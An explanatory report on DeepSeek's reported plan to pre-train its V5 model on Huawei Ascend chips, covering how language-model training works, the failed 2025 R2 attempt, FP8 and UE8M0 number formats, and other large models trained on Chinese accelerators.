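# DeepSeek's reported plan to train its V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips

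## DeepSeek, Huawei and how a language model is trained

On 3 November 2026 the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported, citing several people in the supply chain, that the AI company DeepSeek plans to pre-train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Pre-training is the first and usually most expensive stage of building a language model. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), Ascend chips had until then mainly been used to run existing DeepSeek models, and an attempt to train on them in 2025 had reportedly failed. Eastmoney's copy of the report, *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026), states that a successful run would show for the first time that a top Chinese model can be pre-trained on Chinese hardware.

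DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, develops large language models and publishes their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, so that anyone with enough hardware can run the models. Its V4-Pro model of April 2026 has 1.6 trillion weights, also called parameters. Huawei, the Shenzhen telecommunications company, designs the Ascend chips, which are accelerators, or processors built for the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of a language model's computation. Nvidia, the American market leader, calls its accelerators GPUs, and Huawei calls its own NPUs.

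The research group Epoch AI describes Huawei as China's leading designer of AI chips. It puts the arithmetic speed of Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, at about half that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, names the 950 as the core hardware for V5. Analysts often express computing capacity in H100-equivalents, so two chips half as fast as an H100 count as one. Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking hundreds or thousands of them into one machine, which it calls a SuperPoD (Chinese sources say "supernode").

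US export controls limit what DeepSeek can buy and what Huawei can make. In October 2022 the US government cut China off from Nvidia's high-end accelerators, and a year later it extended the rules to other processors with the same architectures, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Since January 2026, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters have been able to apply for case-by-case licences to sell China the H200, a close relative of the H100, while stronger chips still face a presumption of denial. By November Nvidia had stopped shipping even the licensed chips, and Beijing was restricting H200 imports to reduce its dependence on US technology, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The controls also keep Huawei's manufacturer,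 SMIC, from getting the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. Since December 2024 they have also covered the fast memory that accelerators need.

### One training step

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pre-training repeats one short procedure over trillions of them.

A training step begins with the forward pass, in which a batch of text goes through the model's layers. Each layer multiplies its input by matrices of weights, and for every position in the text the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. The training program then computes a loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 3.0 if it was 0.05.

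The backward pass then computes each weight's gradient, which is how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. It runs from the last layer to the first and uses intermediate results from the forward pass, so the chips must keep those results in memory or recompute them. For every matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass needs about two.

Next the chips exchange gradients. In a large run, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different share of the batch, so the groups compute different gradients. They average these gradients before continuing so that the copies stay identical.

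The last stage of each training step is the update, in which an optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The simplest version multiplies the gradient by a small constant, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the old weight. With a learning rate of 0.0001, for example, a gradient of 2 changes a weight of 0.3000 to 0.2998. DeepSeek used a more elaborate optimiser, Muon, for V4. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model's technical report, gives 33 trillion tokens for the pre-training of V4-Pro, which would take 330,000 steps at 100 million tokens a step (a round number for illustration).

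Gradients are only part of the traffic between chips. V4-Pro's weights take 3.2 terabytes at 16 bits each, and an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best accelerator of 2025, has 128 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 25 chips. Engineers therefore spread the layers, and even single matrices, over many chips, which have to exchange intermediate results in both the forward and backward passes. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports a profile of a V4-Pro training step on 910C chips with baseline settings, in which communication took 52.2% of the time that the chips spent executing programs. Nearly half of that communication time went on averaging gradients and combining partial results within layers, and more than a third on passing results from one group of layers to the next.

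### How inference differs

Inference, running a finished model to answer requests, needs only the forward pass. For each token, every weight in use requires one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP (arithmetic operations). The backward pass adds about four more, so a token takes roughly three times as much computation in training as in inference. The gap in total work is even wider, because pre-training runs trillions of tokens through the model in a single job that must finish within weeks or months to be useful.

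Inference is also easy to divide. A company can serve a model from many separate groups of chips, each handling its own users independently. If one group fails, its requests can go to another. In training, all the groups must exchange data at the end of every step, so training depends heavily on the interconnect, the links between accelerators. These links vary in speed even in good systems. According to Epoch AI, a GPU in Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others in the rack, but only 100 to chips outside it.

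Inference, however, is often limited by memory speed, because a model writes its answer one token at a time and has to read its weights from memory again for each one. Training processes many tokens at once and so does more arithmetic per read, but it also stalls when data arrive late. To move data faster, chip designers use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of several stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. HBM is hard to make, and Epoch AI considers it the main bottleneck in Huawei's production.

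### Experts and number formats

V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Each token uses 49 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters, or about 3%. These active parameters largely determine how much computation is needed, which is far less than if every token used all the parameters, but the full 1.6 trillion must still fit in memory.

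The design creates extra traffic because different chips hold different experts. Each token's data must travel to the right chips and the results must travel back, in a pattern that changes with the text. In the Shenzhen profile, this traffic took up only 14.5% of communication time, which *SLAI T-Rex* attributes to the SuperPoD's fast links. Huawei's approach of tightly linking many chips suits this kind of model better than a comparison of individual chips would suggest.

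Engineers also reduce memory use and computing time by storing numbers in fewer bits. BF16, a common training format, uses 16 bits per number. It covers the same range as the standard 32-bit format but keeps only two or three significant digits. FP8 uses 8 bits, which halves memory use and data traffic compared with BF16 and roughly doubles the speed of arithmetic on chips with circuits for it. It is also much less precise. Small gradients can round to zero, and rounding errors over hundreds of thousands of steps may spoil a training run that looked healthy at the start.

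One remedy is to give each small block of numbers its own scale factor, so that the values fit into the narrow range of FP8. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) describes DeepSeek's V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters, as the first success of this method at that size, on Nvidia's Hopper chips (the generation of the H100). The paper also notes that converting between formats takes time and memory and reduces precision. Moving the method to another maker's chip therefore means matching number formats as well as speed.

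### Utilisation, kernels and software

No cluster reaches the speed on its chips' data sheets. The usual measure of what remains is model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU:

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{FLOP the model needs per token} \times \text{tokens per second per chip}}{\text{peak FLOP per second of the chip}}$$

Training V4-Pro takes about 6 × 49 billion = 294 billion FLOP per token, excluding some of the arithmetic that grows with the length of the text. If each chip has a peak of 1 PFLOPS (10^15 FLOP per second) and the cluster processes 1,000 tokens per second per chip, each chip does 2.94 × 10^14 useful operations per second, and the MFU is 29.4%. Recomputing results to save memory does not count as useful work.

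The rest of the time goes on communication that does not overlap with computing, gaps when one group of layers has no input from the previous group, and other stalls. Much of this depends on software. The Shenzhen team raised V4-Pro's MFU from 11.67% to 34.22% without changing the hardware, so 1,000 chips did the work that would have taken more than 2,900 with the team's original settings.

Part of that gain came from better kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on an accelerator, such as a matrix multiplication. One training step in Shenzhen ran 206,503 compute kernels. Those for ordinary matrix multiplication kept the chip's matrix engine more than 90% busy. The kernels for V4's sparse attention, in which a token draws on a selection of earlier tokens, took about a quarter of the computing time, and the arithmetic units were idle for most of that time while data was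 being moved. A new model design can run badly on a chip until someone writes good kernels for that combination of design and chip.

Programmers write kernels for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and for Ascend with CANN, Huawei's counterpart. A kernel written for one company's chips does not run on the other's. Huawei first released CANN in 2018, and Epoch AI judges it far less mature than CUDA. It attributes the gap to a feedback loop in which leading AI companies push Nvidia's hardware to its limits and run into weak spots, which Nvidia then fixes. In *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chu (2026) explains that developers tuned the software for running large models to CUDA for years, and the Ascend side had to spend much time adapting it. Epoch AI thinks Chinese labs could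 start a similar loop for Huawei if they put enough demanding work on Ascend.

### When one chip fails

The exchange of gradients makes a training run fragile. If one chip stops in the middle of a step, its gradients are missing, and thousands of working chips sit idle until engineers or an automatic system replace it. A slow chip delays every step for all the others. A chip that keeps running but returns wrong numbers is worse, because averaging the gradients spreads its errors to every copy of the model.

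Checkpoints protect against all of these. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the run, containing the weights, the optimiser's stored values and the place reached in the data. After a fault, the run restarts from the last good one. If each chip fails on average once in five years, a cluster of 10,000 will have a failure about every four and a half hours, or some 330 in a two-month run. With hourly checkpoints, each failure destroys half an hour of work on average, and together they waste around 11% of the run, not counting the time to restart. Saving more often reduces the loss but means writing more data, and V4-Pro's weights in 32-bit form fill 6.4 terabytes each time.

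Slower chips lead to more failures because a run needs more of them to finish in the same time. If the chips are half as fast, the run needs twice as many and has about twice as many chip failures, assuming each chip is equally reliable. Very large linked systems also need more switches, ports and optical modules than a rack of 72 chips, and fail more often, according to Epoch AI.

### Pre-training and post-training

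Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pre-training to make it useful. For V4, DeepSeek first made specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding. It fine-tuned each one on good examples, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the kinds that score well more likely. DeepSeek then merged the specialists by distillation, training a single model to match their outputs.

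Fine-tuning uses the same four-part step as pre-training. Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that a Shenzhen team that included Huawei post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend chips, updating all of the model's weights. This is evidence that the kernels, memory management and links can cope with a model of this size. It is much weaker evidence that they can sustain pre-training, which starts from random weights and has to stay numerically stable for weeks, usually on many more chips. The team started with weights that already worked and used 10,000 examples, while DeepSeek had built the model from 33 trillion tokens.

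Part of the Shenzhen work is called "continued pre-training" because the model again learned to predict text, this time about operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. The term can mislead, because the work started from DeepSeek's finished model. The November report on V5, in Eastmoney's copy, makes the same distinction and states that the Shenzhen project did not involve pre-training a base model.

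## 2025: DeepSeek serves its models on Ascend but fails to train on it

Ascend chips first ran DeepSeek's models on a large scale at the Spring Festival of 2025, days after R1 had made DeepSeek famous. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, and DeepSeek made it from V3 by reinforcement learning. The November 2026 article, as copied by Eastmoney, takes its account of the deployment from *昇腾崛起* ("The Rise of Ascend"), a book by Fang Xingdong of Zhejiang University. On 28 January, the eve of the lunar new year, Huawei's leadership decided that its cloud division should quickly support DeepSeek. By the second day of the new year, the two companies had set up and checked more than 3,000 Ascend chips, and V3 and R1 were running in Huawei Cloud's data centre in Gui'an, in south-west China. According to Fang, Huawei's founder Ren Zhengfei spent the whole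 holiday directing the teams handling the traffic.

Other companies soon offered the models on Ascend too. SiliconFlow, an AI cloud company, had been discussing this with Huawei's Ascend team since V3 came out on 26 December 2024, and launched its service around 1 February. Soon afterwards, more than 80 Chinese companies were serving DeepSeek models on Ascend and over 20 more were testing them, according to 陳 of the financial news site cnyes, who cited the Chinese outlet Yicai.

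Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in a conference speech in September 2025 that Huawei's engineers had worked until 30 April to bring inference on the 910B and 910C chips up to what customers needed. He also acknowledged that customers had raised many issues with Ascend after DeepSeek published its models (Xu, 2025, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*).

### The attempt to train R2

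On 14 August 2025 the Financial Times, citing three people, reported that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Ascend chips. The three people said that after R1's release Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend instead of Nvidia's chips, according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs*. DeepSeek then had persistent technical problems while training R2. Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's office, but DeepSeek still did not complete a successful training run on Ascend. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and planned to use Ascend for inference. TrendForce's *DeepSeek R2 Model Launch Reportedly Delayed Amid Huawei Ascend Chip Hurdles* (2025) reports that in mid-August the two companies were still working to get R2 to run on Ascend.

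DeepSeek had planned to release R2 in May. The Financial Times blamed the delay mainly on the trouble with the chips, according to *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025). KrASIA's *DeepSeek delays R2 launch over chip woes* (2025) gives another reason, that labelling the training data took longer than planned. TrendForce also cites a June Reuters report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was dissatisfied with R2's performance, and a claim by the Chinese site Mydrivers that DeepSeek was badly short of high-end GPUs. If Mydrivers was right, DeepSeek had a reason to try Ascend apart from what officials wanted.

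Accounts differ on when the official pressure began. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025) dates it to April, when the US government banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China. That would have left DeepSeek only weeks to move its training to a new platform before the planned release. The other accounts put the pressure after R1's release in January, which is more plausible. SiliconANGLE also wrongly credits the Financial Times's sources to Reuters. *DeepSeek's launch of new AI model delayed by Huawei chip issues* (Mishra, 2025), the Reuters item, only relays the Financial Times story. All the coverage therefore goes back to one article and its three unnamed sources, and none of these outlets quotes a reply from DeepSeek or Huawei.

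The article lists unstable chips, slower links between chips and software inferior to Nvidia's. It is less clear whether these problems caused the R2 failure. insideHPC attributes the list to the article's sources, but The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* presents it as industry sources' opinion of Chinese chips in general. Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the newspaper that Huawei was having "growing pains" and that leading models trained on its chips were "a matter of time".

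The published accounts do not specify the model of Ascend chip, the number of chips or the stage of training. The stage matters most for judging the plan for V5. If R2 was to have a new base model, DeepSeek failed at pre-training, which it now reportedly plans to do on Ascend. If R2 was to be an existing base model with more reinforcement learning, as R1 was, the precedent is weaker, because the chips would have had to switch between generating answers and updating weights, which has its own difficulties.

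### Unstable chips

Chips fail often in any large run. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, in the 54 days it spent pre-training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in pre-training on 32,000 GPUs, and hardware caused 78% of them. The cluster still spent 95% to 97% of its time on effective training, largely because software handled many of the restarts automatically.

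Whether a training run survives depends on how the average time between failures compares with the checkpoint interval and the restart time. If a cluster saves a checkpoint every hour and fails at random every 40 minutes on average, it will get through a full hour without a failure only about 22% of the time. The rest of the time, it loses the work done since the last checkpoint.

New hardware tends to make both numbers worse. *SIGMA* (2025), a paper about training on new accelerators, notes that alert systems built for mature platforms often miss the new kinds of failure, so engineers have to find the fault themselves. If a search takes six hours on a 2,048-chip job, it wastes more than 12,000 chip-hours. *L4* (2025) examined 428 failed training jobs and found that hardware faults were the most common cause, followed by user errors such as wrong settings and faulty code. A team that is new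 to a platform will probably make more of these errors.

Chips that return wrong numbers are hard to find. In the run on 32,000 GPUs, numerical problems caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers. Finding the cause took from several hours to several days. Engineers can look for faulty chips by repeating the same steps on different machines and comparing the results, but this works only if every operation always gives the same output for the same input. On a new platform, a faulty chip, a mistake in a kernel and a badly chosen learning rate can all show up as a sudden jump in the loss.

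### Slow links

Slow links between chips mainly make training take longer. DeepSeek had already had to work around them on Nvidia hardware, when it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Nvidia cut the speed of its links within a server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with US rules, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). During V3's training, sending tokens to their experts on other servers and collecting the results took about as long as the computation, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

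DeepSeek's engineers hid most of this delay. They wrote a schedule called DualPipe that lets a chip compute on one part of the batch while data from another part is in transit. They also designed the model to send each token to experts on at most four servers. With these changes, training reached an MFU of about 43.7%, and each step took just under 20 seconds.

This trick has a limit. If part of a step needs 10 seconds of computing and 10 seconds of communication, and the two overlap completely, that part takes 10 seconds. With links half as fast, communication takes 20 seconds, so the whole part takes 20 seconds and the chips sit idle for half of it. The run would still finish, but it would take twice as long or need many more chips, which would mean more failures. Links can also drop out briefly, and Zhao and colleagues warn that even brief interruptions can crash a job when its experts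 are spread over many chips.

It is unclear how far the complaint about slow links applies to Huawei's best system of 2025, a SuperPoD of 384 910C chips launched in March. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on the cloud version of this machine, reports that data transfer between chips is less than 3% slower across servers than within one. Xu's figures imply that each 910C can exchange about 800 gigabytes per second, twice the H800's speed within a server. The complaint would apply better if DeepSeek used older Ascend servers, or if it needed several SuperPoDs, which exchange data over a separate, slower network.

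### Weak software

DeepSeek had written V3's training system for Nvidia's chips. Its engineers reserved 20 of the H800's processor cores for communication and programmed them partly in PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language. They adjusted by hand how many cores computed and how many moved data. Moving to Ascend meant replacing or rewriting all of this code.

A missing kernel stops the program immediately, so it is easy to find, and a slow kernel only makes the run take longer. A kernel that gives slightly wrong results does more damage, because the run continues with bad gradients and the loss may not become abnormal until days later. The engineers then have to return to a checkpoint from before the error began, if they can work out when that was.

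Inference avoids most of this because it needs only the forward pass and each group of chips works independently. This is why DeepSeek and Huawei could get V3 and R1 running within days in January but failed to train R2 over the following months. Huawei acted on its customers' complaints about software. On 5 August, nine days before the Financial Times article, Xu promised to open-source most of CANN by the end of 2025 and publish the interfaces of the rest, which would let outside programmers find and fix faults themselves.

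### The 910B and 910C

The Ascend chips of that time were the 910B and the 910C. The 910C has two identical processor dies (pieces of silicon) in one package, and they share eight stacks of memory. Each die has 24 cores for matrix multiplication and 48 for simpler work, such as adding two lists of numbers element by element. The 910B has one die and roughly half the 910C's speed and memory.

Xu put the computing power of the 384-chip SuperPoD at up to 300 PFLOPS, or about 0.78 PFLOPS per 910C at 16-bit precision. Test results from Zhao and colleagues imply a BF16 peak of about 0.99 PFLOPS for the H800, the chip on which DeepSeek had trained V3. The 910C's theoretical peak was therefore nearly four-fifths of the H800's. The fraction may have been smaller in practice, since DeepSeek reportedly found in its own tests that the 910C had about 60% of an H100's inference performance.

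The gap was much wider in FP8. The 910B and 910C have circuits for 16-bit numbers and 8-bit whole numbers (INT8) but none for FP8, so a 910C had about two-fifths of the H800's peak FP8 speed.

DeepSeek had trained V3 largely in a variant of FP8 called E4M3, which gives each number one sign bit, four exponent bits and three fraction bits. Most of the matrix multiplications used it, in both the forward and the backward pass. More sensitive parts, such as the attention calculations and the choice of experts, stayed in BF16 or 32-bit numbers. Even on Nvidia's H800, FP8 training required a workaround, because the chip keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up the products in an FP8 multiplication. In one of DeepSeek's tests, this caused errors of nearly 2%. DeepSeek's kernels therefore moved the partial sums to 32-bit storage after every 128 elements. In trials on smaller models, the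 loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss in BF16 training. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) takes this custom work as evidence that earlier FP8 methods had not been stable enough to save money.

Huawei's CloudMatrix384 paper argues that INT8 can be about as efficient as FP8. That is reasonable for inference, because the weights are fixed and engineers can choose a suitable scale for them in advance. Training is harder because gradients vary widely in size. INT8 values are evenly spaced, so the largest is only 127 times the smallest above zero. In the FP8 format E4M3, the largest is 448 and the smallest about 0.002, a ratio of roughly 230,000. INT8 would therefore round many more small gradients to zero.

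DeepSeek's natural choice on a 910B or 910C would have been BF16. The lack of FP8 made a run on Ascend slower and more expensive and forced DeepSeek to change a method it had already tested. But it cannot by itself explain why no run succeeded, because other teams trained large models on Ascend chips without FP8.

### V3.1 and the UE8M0 format

On 21 August 2025, a week after the Financial Times article, DeepSeek released V3.1 and announced that the model used a "UE8M0 FP8 Scale". It added in a comment that the format "is designed for the upcoming next-generation domestic chips" (translation from Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring*). Shares in the Chinese chip designer Cambricon rose 20% in a day.

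UE8M0 is a format for the scale factors that go with blocks of FP8 numbers. The name stands for unsigned, eight exponent bits and no fraction bits, so a UE8M0 number can only be a power of two. If *q* is a number in FP8 and *b* is the byte that holds the scale factor of its block, the real value is

$$x = 2^{\,b-127} \times q$$

With *b* = 117 and *q* = 12, for example, the value is 12 × 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.0117. A chip can multiply by a power of two just by adding to the exponent, which is quick and needs no rounding of the fraction. But the ideal scale factor usually lies between two powers of two, and rounding it up to the next one can leave almost the top half of the FP8 range unused.

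E4M3 is a format for the numbers in a block, and UE8M0 is a format for the scale factor they share, so The Decoder is wrong to describe the change as a move away from E4M3. Geopolitechs writes that UE8M0 reduces the load on memory bandwidth by 75%, which fits the scale factors alone, if they shrink from 32 bits to 8. A block of 128 FP8 numbers takes 1,024 bits, so the block and its scale factor together would shrink from 1,056 bits to 1,032, or by about 2%.

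Compatibility with new hardware is a better reason for the change. According to IT Services Circle's *What Is UE8M0 FP8 and Why It's Boosting China's Next‑Gen AI Chips*, UE8M0 scale factors are part of MXFP8, a format that the Open Compute Project, an industry group, standardised in 2023. A chip that supports MXFP8 can apply the scale factors inside its matrix engine. On the H800, DeepSeek had to send partial results to the chip's general-purpose cores for this step, which took extra time. Zhao and colleagues had asked chipmakers for built-in scaling in May 2025 and cited Nvidia's Blackwell generation as an example. The format is therefore not specifically Chinese, and it was not entirely new to DeepSeek, because V3 had already used powers of two for some scale factors.

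DeepSeek did not name the maker of the coming chips or say whether they were for training or inference, and it did not respond to Jiang's request for comment, according to *DeepSeek’s ‘UE8M0 FP8’ innovation seen as boost for China’s AI self-sufficiency*. Many observers suspected the maker was Huawei, and four weeks later Xu announced that the Ascend 950 would support MXFP8. But nearly all the leading Chinese chipmakers were in talks with DeepSeek, according to a Phoenix News report that Geopolitechs cites, and Cambricon and Moore Threads already had chips with FP8. Trivium China's *DeepSeek nudges Chinese chipmakers on FP8 support* (2025) judged that the markets had misunderstood the comment. The comment was not evidence that DeepSeek had trained V3.1 on Chinese chips, because Nvidia's chips can use such scale factors too and DeepSeek had built V3.1 from an earlier checkpoint of V3.

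### What became of R2

DeepSeek never released a model under the name R2. V3.1 could either answer at once or reason step by step, which made a separate series of reasoning models unnecessary (Goldman, 2025, *China’s DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*). DeepSeek kept the letter V for its later main models, including V4. How much of the work on R2 went into them is unknown.

Within three weeks of the Financial Times article, The Information's *DeepSeek Opts for Huawei Chips to Train Some Models* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the effort, that DeepSeek had decided to train some of its smaller models on Huawei's chips. Training a small model takes fewer chips, so failures are rarer and less data has to move between them. DeepSeek stayed with Nvidia for its largest models. In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing the next one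 on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips.

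## Large models that other teams trained on Chinese chips, 2025 to 2026

By August 2025, when the Financial Times reported DeepSeek's failure with R2, Huawei had already pre-trained two large language models on Ascend chips. Huawei's engineers had designed the chips and written their software, and could shape the models to suit both. DeepSeek, by contrast, had to move a working system from Nvidia's platform in a few months. Meituan, China Telecom and others have since trained models on Chinese chips.

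### Pangu Ultra

*Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes Huawei's first model, which is dense, so every token passes through all 135 billion parameters. Huawei trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips in servers of eight. Each chip had 64 gigabytes of memory, which matches the 910B. At six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Huawei reports an MFU of 52%, compared with about 43.7% for DeepSeek's V3 on Nvidia chips, but a high MFU is easier to reach with a dense model because it has no experts and so no traffic between them. At that MFU, if a 910B peaks at 0.39 PFLOPS, half the speed of a 910C, the run took about 75 days without interruptions.

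Huawei first reached 43%, largely by cutting the time that chips spent waiting for each other. It had divided the model's layers among eight groups of chips, each of which passes its results to the next. While this pipeline fills at the start of a step and empties at the end, some groups have nothing to do. If there are *p* groups and the batch comes in *n* pieces, the idle share of the time is

$$\frac{p-1}{p-1+n}$$

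With 8 groups and 16 pieces, the idle share is 7/23, or about 30%. Huawei then gave each group six thin slices of the model from different depths instead of one thick slice. Each piece of text passed through every group six times but took a sixth as long each time, so the pipeline filled and emptied faster. The idle share fell to 7/(7 + 6 × 16), or 6.8%.

Much of the remaining gain came from kernels that combine several operations. One splits a matrix multiplication into small parts and sends the finished parts while it computes the rest, which hides much of the communication time.

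The loss never jumped during the run, which Huawei credits to two changes to the model. First, Pangu Ultra normalises the numbers in a layer, rescaling them to a standard size, both before and after each sub-layer instead of only before. The scale of each sub-layer's output starts at a value proportional to 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. With 94 layers, this value is about 0.03 for an attention sub-layer, so no single layer can change the sum of the layers' outputs much early in training. Second, the model started from smaller random weights. Neither change is specific to Ascend, but both are especially useful on a new platform, where the cause of a jump in the loss is hard to find.

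In Huawei's own tests, the finished Pangu Ultra scored 80.8% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, against 79.8% for DeepSeek's R1. Before post-training, it scored 97% on the harder part of RACE, a reading test, against 51% for V3, but only 61% on DROP, another reading test, against 89% for V3. These gaps may mean that the training data resembled some of the tests, so the scores are weak evidence that Huawei had caught up. Pangu Ultra also takes more computation to run than R1, because it uses 135 billion parameters for each token and R1 uses 37 billion.

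### Pangu Ultra MoE

A month later Huawei moved to mixture-of-experts models, the kind that DeepSeek builds. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes one with 718 billion parameters, of which 39 billion are active. Huawei trained it on about 6,000 Ascend chips and raised the MFU from 18.9% to 30.0%.

Before training, the engineers simulated about 10,000 combinations of depth, width and number of experts on the 910B. The chip's matrix engine multiplies blocks of 16 by 16 numbers, so they chose matrix dimensions that are multiples of 256, which still divide evenly into such blocks when several chips share a matrix. The chip's arithmetic is also fast relative to its memory and links, so a few wide layers suit it better than many narrow ones. In the simulation, a design with 61 layers trained nearly 15% faster than one with 66 layers of the same width. The simulator predicted that a step of the final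 model would take 15.5 seconds, but it took 17.2.

Four software changes account for the rise in MFU. One of them saved memory. In the backward pass, Huawei recomputed only selected results that take a lot of memory to store but little time to recompute, rather than whole layers, and moved some others to the host computer's memory. According to the paper, this change raised the MFU from 18.9% to about 21.9%.

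A new schedule then brought it to 24.3%. While one piece of the batch waits for data in its backward pass, the chips compute the forward pass of another piece. DeepSeek's DualPipe works similarly, but Huawei rejected it because it needs twice as much memory for the weights. Huawei also sent tokens across the slow links between servers only as often as necessary and distributed them to experts mostly over the fast links inside each server. Together these measures overlapped 95% of the communication with computation.

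The largest gain, to 28.2%, came from changes on the CPUs that send instructions to the accelerators. When a CPU falls behind, its accelerators run out of work and the rest of the cluster waits for them. Huawei tied each process to fixed CPU cores. It also sent long matrix multiplications early, which gave the CPU time to prepare the short operations that followed. Combining kernels added the last 1.8 percentage points.

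The speed given in the paper is lower than an MFU of 30% would suggest. The cluster processed 1.46 million tokens a second, or about 243 per chip. With 39 billion active parameters, that is 57 trillion useful operations per chip per second, about 15% of a peak of 0.39 PFLOPS. Huawei may have counted other arithmetic, such as attention, or measured against a lower peak. Using the 30% figure to estimate the speed of another run could give a result up to twice too high.

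In Huawei's tests, the model performed about as well as R1, which was then four months old. It scored 81.3% on AIME 2024, slightly above R1, and 64.3% on the programming test LiveCodeBench, slightly below R1's 65.9%.

### LongCat-2.0

Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, had the biggest cluster. It opened a preview of LongCat-2.0 for testing on 24 April 2026, the day DeepSeek released V4, according to GMT8 Press' *Meituan's trillion-level parameter large model open testing* (2026). It released the model on 30 June. Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, lists 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active, and more than 35 trillion training tokens. All three figures are close to V4-Pro's.

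The card states that training took place entirely on "AI ASIC superpods" (an ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of task) and used "millions of accelerator-days". The usual figure for the cluster is more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators, as in TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM*. Accounts differ on whether this figure is official. *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's technical blog by the browser company Tabbit, attributes the figure to that blog, but xyzlabs's *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* states that Meituan has not officially given the number.

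According to Tabbit's summary, Meituan divided the work in six ways at once. Each group of chips held a copy of the model and processed different texts. Within a group, the chips divided up the layers, the experts, single large matrices and very long texts. Meituan also spread LongCat's lookup table for short sequences of tokens over many chips, because its 135 billion parameters take up scarce memory. Looking up an entry takes almost no arithmetic, so the table lets the model store more without slowing its calculations.

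Fast links joined up to 48 machines into a superpod, and a slower network connected the superpods. This arrangement raised training speed by about 30%. To save memory, each copy of the model stored only part of the optimiser's values.

Meituan also made its kernels deterministic and summed numbers from different chips in a fixed order, so that engineers could repeat a step exactly when looking for a faulty chip. It ran other checks for flipped bits.

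The model card reports no rollbacks and no unrecoverable jumps in the loss. A rollback here probably means returning to an earlier checkpoint because the training itself had gone wrong. Hardware must still have failed often. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 50,000 chips has a failure about every 53 minutes.

#### Which chips Meituan used

Meituan has not named the chips, but it disclosed that each had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes, and that memory was the main bottleneck. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, conclude that Meituan used the Ascend 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, or a comparable Chinese chip. They rule out the 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, and the versions of the Ascend 950, which have between 112 and 144.

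Online commentators have guessed the 910C instead, because Meituan's blog acknowledges HCCL, Huawei's library for exchanging data between Ascend chips. This suggests Huawei chips, but they could equally be 910Bs. The superpods are better evidence for the 910C, because Huawei's SuperPoD of 384 910Cs also has 48 servers with eight chips each.

The memory limit may not exclude the 910C, because training software can treat its two 64-gigabyte dies as separate devices. In a test on Ascend, *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) counts 384 910C cards as 768 devices. If Meituan counted the same way, its 50,000 accelerators were about 25,000 910Cs. Their total computing power would be close to that of 50,000 910Bs, because one die is about as fast as a 910B.

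#### What Meituan withheld

Meituan has not published the run's MFU, failure rate or exact length, or the time lost to checkpoints and restarts. Tabbit's summary gives the length only as "more than a month" and the failure rate only as a fall of more than 70%, without the initial rate.

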